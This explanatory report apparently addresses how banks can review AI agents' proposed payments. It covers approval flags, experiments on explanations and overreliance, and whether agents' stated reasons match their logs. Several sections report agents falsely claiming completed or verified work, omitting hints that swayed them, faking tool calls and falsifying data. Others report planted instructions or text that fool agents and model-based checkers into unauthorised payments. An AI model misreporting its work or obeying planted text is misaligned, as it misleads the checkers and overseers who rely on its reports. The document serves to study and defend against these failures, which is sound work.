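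Past approvals are therefore a poor guide to what an agent should do without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Many tools nevertheless offer a "don't ask again" button, and 62% of Claude Code users have either clicked it for shell commands or switched off the prompts. A bank that raised an agent's payment limit because checkers had approved its last thousand payments might be relying on approvals given out of fatigue.

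### Four rules for flags

The Citigroup error and the arithmetic suggest that a packet should contain few flags, ranked by consequence, and that each flag should include the fact behind it and come from a source other than the agent. The evidence is stronger for some of these rules than for others.

The case for showing few flags rests mainly on the arithmetic and on the testers' decline. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, also warns that sending every agent action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals. Merging flags that share a cause is safer than filtering them out. On the morning of the Citigroup error, a monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team raised the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. One typing mistake produced all 711 messages, and a single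 line with the basket's total and its limit could have replaced them. Even a short message can fail. The final confirmation was one small window with a correct total, and the trader still clicked "OK".

An earlier Citigroup loss supports ranking alerts by consequence. In May 2018 a client's trade needed a purchase and a sale of the same size to go through together, and the exchange rejected both orders as too large. The desk that handled rejections worked through its alerts in sequence because its monitoring tool did not rank them. It resubmitted part of the purchase in time for the closing auction but noticed the rejected sale only after the auction, and the firm lost $2.7 million. A list sorted by value would have put the two orders next to each other. Citigroup's review called for ranking by value, but four years later, in a different system, the warning about the $444 billion basket was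 at the bottom of the list.

Neither incident proves that a ranked list would have changed anyone's decision. Proving that would take a test like the one by Hossain and colleagues, in which two of the screens showed identical facts but only one was organised around the consequences. A bank should also decide what counts as a consequence. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone. By that standard, a EUR 50,000 payment that the bank cannot recall may belong above a EUR 500,000 credit limit that it can lower again before the customer draws on it.

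A warning needs its own rule when the software cannot calculate the consequence. Citigroup's warning about missing market data should have been at the top of the list or stopped the order, because an order with an unknown total might be any size.

A checker can confirm or dismiss a flag faster when it includes the fact that triggered it. "Account ends 9020, last payment went to 4471, no call to the supplier on record" gives the checker three things to look up, while "high risk" gives none. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers some support from 290 reports of coding agents damaging or mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains. The reports cover only things that went wrong, so they can't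 show how often a vague prompt does no harm. Specific reasons also stop helping when there are too many of them. Each line in Citigroup's pop-up gave the limit the order had crossed, but there were hundreds of lines, too many to be useful.

The last rule has the most direct test behind it, although the reviewer in that test was a machine. Anthropic's automatic checker is a language model, and Anthropic feared that the agent could persuade it to approve a bad action. It therefore removed the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, so the checker saw only the user's requests and the agent's commands. When Anthropic put the removed text back, the checker did worse on the 52 real cases. Removing the user's requests as well produced the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. For a bank, this suggests that whatever raises the flags should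 read the customer's original order and the queued instruction, and ignore the agent's account of them.

AWS is stricter and advises using fixed rules to decide how risky an action is, because an attacker could plant text that leads a language model to rate a dangerous request as harmless. Planted text can't change the result of a rule such as "payee account changed within 30 days", but the date of the change has to come from a log that the agent cannot write to. Otherwise the date could be altered, which is also why an editable supplier record cannot verify a payment.

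## Experiments on whether AI explanations help people spot errors

Anthropic's automatic checker made worse decisions when it could read the agent's own text. Researchers have run similar tests on people, usually by showing a participant a question and an AI's answer, which the participant can accept or overrule. The AI's explanation corresponds to the agent-written rationale. Because the researchers know which answers are wrong, they can calculate unsafe and legitimate approval rates from the answers people accept.

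None of these experiments recruited bank or audit staff. Almost all the participants were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and they judged product reviews, trivia and public claims. The results are therefore better evidence of how people in general read an AI's reasons than of how a trained checker reviews a payment.

### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

Early experiments made explanations look more useful than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with this AI more often would have raised their score, even if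 they had ignored its reasons.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions like those on the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and after they filtered out some participants, about 100 remained for each version of the screen. Every version with AI help showed the AI's answer and its confidence, a percentage estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. Some versions also explained the answer, by highlighting words in a review or giving a short written argument for the answer to a logic question.

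Participants who saw the AI's answer and its confidence figure scored 89% on the beer reviews, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an argument for the AI's answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

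The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, participants who saw its explanation did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help. They also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and stopped trusting its reasons.

Participants liked explanations more than their own scores justified. On the logic questions, 63% of those who saw one version of the written arguments rated the AI's help as useful, against 45% of those who saw only the confidence figure, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A bank that asked its checkers whether the rationale helped them would learn little about how many errors they caught. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes an explanation's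 plausibility to readers from its utility, meaning whether it helps them reach their goal. Whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer is a separate question.

The explanations in these tests were highlighted words or arguments written by people, but Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations from ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten Wikipedia passages for each claim and asked it to explain whether the claim was true. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

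Five groups of 16 people received different kinds of help. The table gives the share of claims they judged correctly, split by whether ChatGPT's explanation had the right verdict.

| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
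| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Participants who read a wrong explanation accepted its verdict 65% of the time. They were therefore right 35% of the time, which was worse than people who had no help. People who read the passages were right 54% of the time. That gap is wide, although the groups were small and people within them varied a lot. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed that some needed more care.

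This danger doesn't show in the results for all claims combined. Participants with the explanation scored 74% and took 1.0 minutes per claim, while those with the passages scored 73% and took 2.5 minutes. The explanation therefore looks like the better choice, and more so as the AI improves. If the rates in the table stayed the same and ChatGPT were right 99% of the time, people with the explanation would be right on 86% of claims and people with the passages on 79%. But readers of the explanation would still miss six or seven of every ten wrong proposals, compared with four or five for readers of the passages.

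### When the explanation makes checking cheap

A participant would have had to read ten passages averaging 188 words each to check one of ChatGPT's explanations properly. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit and often sensibly decide to go along with the AI. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes an error quicker to find.

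Five studies with a total of 731 people used mazes to test whether AI explanations help people spot errors. Each maze had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one of them, and it was right 80% of the time. Some groups also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

The first study used three sizes of maze. On the small and medium ones, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. Solving a maze that large takes much longer than following a line. Without the line, people relied on the AI more as the mazes became harder, so checkers may rely too much on an agent if the packet for a complicated deal gives only its conclusion.

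Later studies varied the effort needed to check the explanation. Instead of a line, some people got the path as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace. Others got a line that turned blue after it crossed a wall. People relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check, and when the researchers paid more for a correct answer.

A simplified rule captures the argument. A reviewer checks a proposal when

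chance that it is wrong × chance that the check would reveal the error × what a missed error costs the reviewer > effort of the check

As an invented example, suppose a checker would give up 100 hours of work to avoid having approved a fraudulent payment, and that the check always reveals the fraud. At the Irish fraud rate of 1 in 10,000, checking an ordinary payment is worth at most 36 seconds. Checking a payment with a flag that is right 3.5% of the time is worth up to three and a half hours. A checker can compare two account numbers on one screen in 36 seconds, but can't find the last payment in another system and ring the supplier in that time. A checker who skips those longer steps on ordinary payments may therefore not be lazy or careless.

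The same rule applies to an agent's rationale. If it puts the old and new account numbers next to their ledger entries, a checker can see when a statement conflicts with the entries, just as participants could see when the line through the maze crossed a wall. But the maze's walls were always on the screen, whereas highlighting the attached documents would not reveal that nobody had called the supplier.

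### Sources, and whether people open them

Since 2023, many chatbots have added links to their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether the links help. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented assistant named Theta, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw every combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. The researchers prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the sources were real and mostly accurate.

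Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked a similar question and got a more encouraging result. They recruited 208 crowdworkers, who each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. It was wrong on half the claims. One group saw reasons for the verdict, a second saw reasons for the model's certainty or doubt, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window, with one click each. Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research.

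| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| **Warren and colleagues (evidence always available)** | | |
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| With reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
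| With reasons for the certainty or doubt | 71.4% | 32.1% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more likely. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a bank would want.

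Adding an explanation to a wrong answer also raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale and cut the share who would have asked Theta a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. For someone checking a bank action, the equivalent of that question might be a call to the supplier.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source were right 37% of the time, against 24% for those who had sources but left them closed. Across all answers, participants spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not. The participants chose whether to open sources, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway. Even those who opened a source agreed with Theta's wrong answers 63% of the time, so showing people the evidence does not guarantee that they will draw the right conclusion from it.

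Contradictions were a stronger cue. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. Participants accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, among participants who saw only ChatGPT's explanation and rejected a wrong one, 41% gave a contradiction in the text as the reason.

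That cue is probably getting weaker, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and a newer model is likely to contradict itself less often within one paragraph. A reader would then find its errors only by opening the records and comparing them with the paragraph. In a payment packet, the software could check each amount, date and account number in the rationale against the queued instruction and mark any that differ.

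### Why the results differ

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence, but Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers even with sources attached. The disagreement may be partly statistical. In Warren's experiment, people who saw reasons for the verdict accepted four percentage points more wrong verdicts than people who saw none, a difference that could have been due to chance. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a larger difference. Kim and colleagues had more participants, each of whom saw every version, and found a gap of nearly nine points between sources alone and sources with an explanation. Both results are compatible with a small harmful effect that shrinks when the evidence is readily available.

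People opened the evidence more often when it was easier to reach. In Warren's experiment, where the documents opened beside the claim and the explanations referred to them, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In Kim's, where the sources were links to outside websites, about a quarter of the answers with sources led to a click. For a checker, the comparable difference is between a purchase order that opens next to the payment and a reference number to copy into another system.

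Explanations also led people to check less of the evidence, even in Warren's experiment. Of the participants who saw no reasons, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw reasons. Reading less did no measurable harm there, but both documents were short enough to read within the five-minute limit, and the instructions described them as reasonably reliable. The result may not hold for unreliable documents, such as a forged letter from a supplier.

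The available answers also matter. Kim's participants had to choose one of two answers, whereas Warren's could ask for more research without penalty. A bank checker can usually send a payment back with a question, so Warren's task is closer in form. But Warren's participants had no supplier waiting for the money and no colleague complaining about the delay. Even without an explanation, participants declined to use 27% of the right verdicts, which at a bank would mean a serious number of held payments.

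Knowing the subject helps only if what people know is correct. Bansal's results on book reviews suggest that people resist a bad explanation when they can see the answer for themselves, and Si's participants often said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. But when those participants rejected a correct explanation, they were relying on personal knowledge or a guess 46% of the time. One who had toured Alcatraz wrongly believed a claim that its inmates could earn time in a music room. An experienced checker who knows a supplier may resist a false story about a new account, but may also approve a real change of account because the name is familiar.

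The AI made frequent errors in all these experiments. It was wrong on 16% of Bansal's reviews and 35% of the logic questions, 20% of the mazes, 22% of Si's claims and half of the answers in the two later studies. People who see errors this often have much more reason to stay alert than a bank checker who sees one error in a hundred working days, so bank checkers may accept a larger share of wrong answers than the participants did. Professional training and personal responsibility make bank checkers more careful, but no experiment here measures by how much.

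### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have tried designs called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they cannot accept an AI's answer by reflex. Some make reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's. Others make them wait for a set time before the AI's explanation appears.

Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on such designs. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the AI, but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A bank that let its checkers vote on the approval screen might therefore reject the design that helped them most.

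In a bank, the checker could see the exact action, the diff and the source evidence, and choose "approve", "reject" or "unsure" before opening the agent's rationale. The log would then hold two decisions for each payment, one from before the checker read the rationale and one from after. If a checker first doubted a bad payment and then approved it after reading the rationale, the bank would have direct evidence that the rationale did harm, which ordinary logs lack. The extra step wouldn't help if a tired checker simply clicked "approve" both times.

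In Si's timings, reading the passages took about a minute and a half longer per claim than reading the explanation. A checker who forms a view from the documents first does much the same work. As a rough estimate, this would add 13 hours of work for the 517 flagged payments in the earlier example, and under two hours for the 68 payments from the better flag. Recording a first view therefore makes sense for the payments that matter most, but not for every invoice.

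A related design shows the evidence before the AI's answer. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, built one for food scientists who query a database of facts drawn from more than 155,000 papers. They first planted errors in the system and watched five students use it through an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. The students tended to judge the evidence in light of the answer, and to trust the tables too much because they looked orderly. The redesigned screen shows the evidence first and lets the user trace each claim back to its source. Six people with experience in food science then used it, and some spotted mismatches and gaps in the database. The study was small and qualitative, so it does not show whether people catch more errors with the new screen than with the old one, or how much longer they took.

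Lee and colleagues also found that users cannot verify a fact if the system did not retrieve it and they do not already know it. This limit applies to every packet, whatever order the screen reveals things in, so an evidence-first packet would still need its explicit line about the missing call to the supplier.

The best-measured remedy is to show arguments for and against. In Si's experiment, people who read ChatGPT's arguments for both sides were right 56% of the time on claims where its single explanation was wrong, up from 35% with the single explanation. On claims where the single explanation was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, partly because ChatGPT could argue well for the wrong side. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, the refuting argument correctly put him fifth, but the supporting argument stated just as firmly that he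 was third. In about 42% of cases, participants judged by which side sounded stronger, so fluent text could still mislead them.

If those rates held for payments, the remedy would stop 21 more of every 100 wrong payments and hold up 14 more of every 100 good ones. Its value then depends on how rare errors are and what a needless rejection costs:

| Share of payments that are wrong | Needless rejections for each extra error stopped | Highest cost per needless rejection that still pays, if the error loses EUR 184,500 |
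|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6 | about EUR 30,750 |
| 1 in 100 | 66 | about EUR 2,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,666 | about EUR 28 |

The two-sided argument would probably cost more than it saved on ordinary payments. It could easily be worthwhile on payments with a reliable flag, or on proposals for new fraud rules, where a wrong approval can block thousands of customers. The figures come from trivia questions, so the thresholds are illustrative, but the pattern would hold even if they changed a lot.

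Bansal and colleagues tried a similar idea, with a screen that explained only the AI's answer when the AI was confident and also explained the second-best answer when it was not. Participants relied on the AI less when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not improve. When the screen always explained both answers, fewer participants found the explanations useful. Similarly, some people in Warren's experiment found the reasons for doubt helpful, while others found them "very contradictory and confused".

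Another option is to keep the single explanation and add the original documents. Si's participants who had both the passages and the explanation did no better than those with the passages alone, and slightly worse when the explanation was wrong, although neither difference was statistically significant. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, losing the time saved by reading only the explanation. Approval packets normally combine the two in this way, with the agent's summary at the top and the attachments underneath. Si's result is a reason to put the documents first and to keep the agent's text short and tied to particular lines in them.

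### Persuasion studies are a different test

Other studies test whether an AI can change people's minds when it tries to. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The models had their standard safeguards, but the researchers' prompts allowed them to lie.

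The models raised belief in conspiracy theories as well as lowering it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated a model that argued for a conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than one that argued against it, and they trusted AI more afterward. But arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief. It also greatly affected the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for one had little effect on them. A later correction could also undo the effect of the false argument.

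Costello's participants reported how strongly they believed something after a conversation with a model instructed to convince them. A checker instead makes a yes-or-no decision about one payment, usually after reading a few sentences, and can compare the agent's text with an invoice, a ledger and an account number. An agent that prepares payments also has no instruction to persuade anybody, unless an attacker has planted one in an email the agent read. The size of a persuasion effect is therefore a poor basis for forecasting how many bad payments a checker would approve.

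The ratings are relevant to bank checkers, at least as a warning. People found the misleading model more helpful, just as Bansal's participants preferred screens that did not make them more accurate. If checkers praise an agent's explanations, that shows they like reading them, but not that the explanations help them spot errors. The correction result is less reassuring for a bank, because a person can still change their mind the next day, when a Fedwire payment has already gone through.

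## Whether an AI agent's stated reasons match what it did

In those experiments, the explanations were about facts in the outside world, such as Brazil's population, so a reader could look them up. An agent's rationale also includes claims about the agent's own work, for instance that it compared an invoice with an order or contacted a supplier. A checker can test these claims only against a record of what the agent did.

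The claims in an agent's rationale can be false even if the agent is not trying to deceive anyone. A language model writes a rationale by generating text that is likely to follow from the text it already has, not by copying from a log. Notes on real payments often contain words like "confirmed with the supplier", so a model may produce them even if nobody confirmed anything. A rationale may also give reasons that played no part in the choice, cite only the evidence that fits, or repeat a false statement from a document.

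### Reasons written after the choice

Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's step-by-step explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

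Newer "reasoning models" write a long working text before they answer, which might show people how they reached the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, including an expert's supposed opinion, a statement that the model had chosen this answer before, and an answer key obtained without permission. By Young's account, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in the working text 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Working texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a checker can't assume that a detailed rationale is honest.

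Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each kind of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. A language model then judged whether the working text acknowledged the hint. A cruder keyword search looked for mentions of the hint in the working text and in the final answer separately.

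| Model | Acknowledged, Anthropic's 2025 test | Acknowledged, Young's test | Keyword in working text | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Not tested | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Not tested | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Not tested | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |
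| All 12 of Young's models | | 69.7% | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice as high in Young's test as in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed. Scoring the same cases with another method gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but both tests found that models often leave out what influenced them.

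The last column is the most relevant to a bank, because a rationale resembles the final answer more than the working text. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93% of its working texts and in none of its final answers. Young found that all 12 models mentioned the hint more often in their working texts than in their final answers.

Models acknowledged the hint 79% of the time when it was a stolen answer key, 54% when it was a professor's opinion, and 36% when it was their own supposed earlier answer. If this carries over to payments, an agent would be least likely to mention influences that look respectable, such as an email signed by a finance director or a note that the agent had paid the account before.

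Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal values whether the model would call a tool. The classifier could sometimes do this before the model had written any reasoning. Altering those values flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. A similar experiment in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) pushed models towards wrong answers. Some of the models' justifications contained false premises, some drew conclusions that did not follow, and many did both.

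*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a reasonable objection to the hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a clerk might get a tip from a colleague, check it against the invoice and then cite only the invoice. That explanation would be incomplete but not false. A checker can also often ignore whether the agent's reasons came before or after its choice, because the payment is right if the amount, payee and account are right.

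But the agent can leave out the fact that matters most. In the supplier example, it could write that the invoice matches the purchase order and the goods have arrived. Both statements would be true, but the checker would still not know that the account number came from an email.

### Reports of work that the agent did not do

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their tool calls. Twelve models reviewed sets of files, for example to audit a billing service or decide whether a payments program was ready for release. The researchers planted defects in the files and asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as opened if the agent received even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened.

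| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that disclosed that their reviews were incomplete missed the most defects, but their readers knew that someone still had to check. Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% gave no such warning. The share without a warning ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and within the Claude and GPT families the more capable models were no more likely to give one. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false reports, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work.

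*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents wrote for developers during ordinary use against records of the work. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the record supported. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated the success of the task.

One agent reported that it had fixed a fault caused by missing database tables. It had added code to create the tables, but the code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. A log that recorded only the edit would have confirmed that the agent changed the code, but not that the change worked. A bank agent could make the same kind of mistake by writing "account verified" after checking only that the account number has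 the right number of digits, which doesn't show whose account it is.

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of the agent failures that users reported involved an agent misreporting its own actions. This is a share of reported failures, so it does not measure how often agents misreport their actions.

System cards, in which AI companies report safety tests of their models, suggest that newer models misreport their work less. OpenAI simulated ordinary ChatGPT use and predicted about 30% fewer misrepresentations of completed work from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. But the same card describes Sol editing an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, when the script had only assigned the expected value. According to OpenAI's monitoring software, the model knew the claim was untrue.

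OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports of actions or checks. GPT-5.6 Sol made false reports at four times the rate of its successor, Astra. When a search tool was broken, Sol failed to acknowledge it ten times as often as Astra. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than the company's earlier models to fail to report flawed code. However, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the later Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

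These companies evaluated their own products, and an outside test was less favorable. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This is consistent with OpenAI's figure, which estimates a change in how often false reports occur across ordinary chats, while Smyth and colleagues looked only at long tasks the model left unfinished. They did not test Astra.

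They suggest that training may reward a report that looks complete without checking whether the work was done. On a hard task, claiming to have finished takes far less effort than finishing. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by an earlier model, o3. If this explanation is right, false reports are most likely on long, tedious jobs, such as matching 300 invoice lines to deliveries, which are also the jobs a bank would most like to hand to an agent.

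### Statements copied from someone else

An agent can also mislead by repeating a statement without its source. Suppose the thief's email reads "Our bank has confirmed the new account". If the agent writes "New account confirmed", the checker can't tell that the confirmation came only from the sender. OpenAI observed something similar when GPT-5.5 answered health questions. The model often mentioned the diagnosis a patient had proposed, then presented its own conclusion as though it had reached it from the clinical evidence alone.

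The copied statement may also come from a subagent, a helper program that the main agent gives part of the job. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". When Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents, the agents more often opened every file. Some reviews were still incomplete, and 83% to 100% of these, depending on the model, didn't disclose the gap.

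Developers have put more effort into stopping agents from obeying instructions planted in documents than into stopping them from believing lies. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 attacks using planted instructions, some aimed at unauthorised payments. Across 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. A lie about a bank account need not contain an instruction, so an agent that ignores every planted instruction may still believe a letter that falsely reports a change of bank, as a clerk might.

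### Which record settles the claim

In the supplier example, suppose the agent proposes the payment of EUR 184,500 and writes "Bank details confirmed with the supplier". The tool log, which the software around the agent writes each time the agent uses a tool, contains these entries:

| Time | Tool log |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Opened the invoice for EUR 184,500 |
| 09:14:05 | Searched the mailbox for the supplier's name |
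| 09:14:07 | Opened an email giving a new account ending 9020 |
| 09:14:15 | Changed the account on the supplier's record from 4471 to 9020 |
| 09:14:21 | Queued EUR 184,500 for payment to the account ending 9020 |

The log shows that the agent read an email and contacted nobody, so the claim that the details were confirmed is false if it refers to the agent's own work. A member of staff might have called the supplier, but the bank's record of call-backs would then show the call, the number dialled and where the number came from. If that record has no entry, the checker has no evidence that anyone confirmed the details.

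Questioning the agent would give the checker weaker evidence than the log. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld corrections, according to OpenAI's card. In the cases Yang and colleagues collected, agents admitted their mistakes when users challenged them, but the collection included only cases with an admission. A question may prompt the agent to look again, but the checker still has to compare its answer with the log.

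The three kinds of record in the example can support different conclusions:

| Record | Example | Who or what writes it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Bank details confirmed with the supplier" | The agent | What the checker should look for | Whether anyone contacted the supplier |
| Log entry | "09:14:07 Opened an email" | The software that runs the agent's tools | What the agent did, when, and what it received | Whether the content it received was true |
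| Source document | The email | Whoever sent it | What the sender wrote | Whether the sender was the supplier |

A field called "activity log" can be misleading if the agent types the entries itself, because those entries are only the agent's claims about what it did. If the real log shows that the agent asked a subagent to verify the account and received the reply "verified", that proves only that the reply arrived. The checker would also need the subagent's log to see whether the subagent verified the account.

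An incident in July 2026 shows why the agent must not be able to write to the log. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Smyth and colleagues report that the research organisation METR examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and at least 96 showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A bank should therefore take its evidence from the systems that carried out the actions, such as the mail server or the payment queue, and not from a transcript that the agent could alter.

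Even a true claim may be no reason to approve the payment. If the agent had replied to the email and the sender had written back "Yes, those details are correct", the log would support "confirmed with the supplier", although only the thief had confirmed the account. The checker can use the log to see whether the agent did what it claims, but still has to decide whether that was enough.

### Why keep the rationale

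The rationale can help a checker notice a bad payment, although these findings, and the experiments in which explanations made people accept wrong answers more often, give a bank reasons to remove it from the packet. For example, "Bank details confirmed with the supplier" is a definite claim that the checker can refute with five lines of log.

Software can do much of this comparison. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that extracts each claim from a report and checks it against the record of the work. On 419 reports, its average score for identifying faithful and unfaithful ones was 93%, against about 80% for the same model when simply asked to find false claims. The researchers scored it against their own labels, and all the reports came from software work, so a bank would have to repeat the test on its own payments.

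Flagging every unsupported claim would again cause too many false alarms. If 37% of rationales contained such a claim, as in Yang's sample, the earlier example of 10,000 payments would produce about 3,700 flags, at most 20 of them on wrong payments. The rate for payments may well be lower, because a payment involves fewer steps than a programming task. Still, the software should interrupt the checker only over claims the payment depends on, such as who confirmed the account.

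The checker can also use the agent's rationale to find the right clause of a long contract. This works best if each claim links to the log entry or document behind it, because a claim with no link would then stand out. Yang and colleagues note that Hasan and Biswas, who studied safety failures in coding agents, recommend tying agents' status reports to command records, diffs and checks of the system's actual state.

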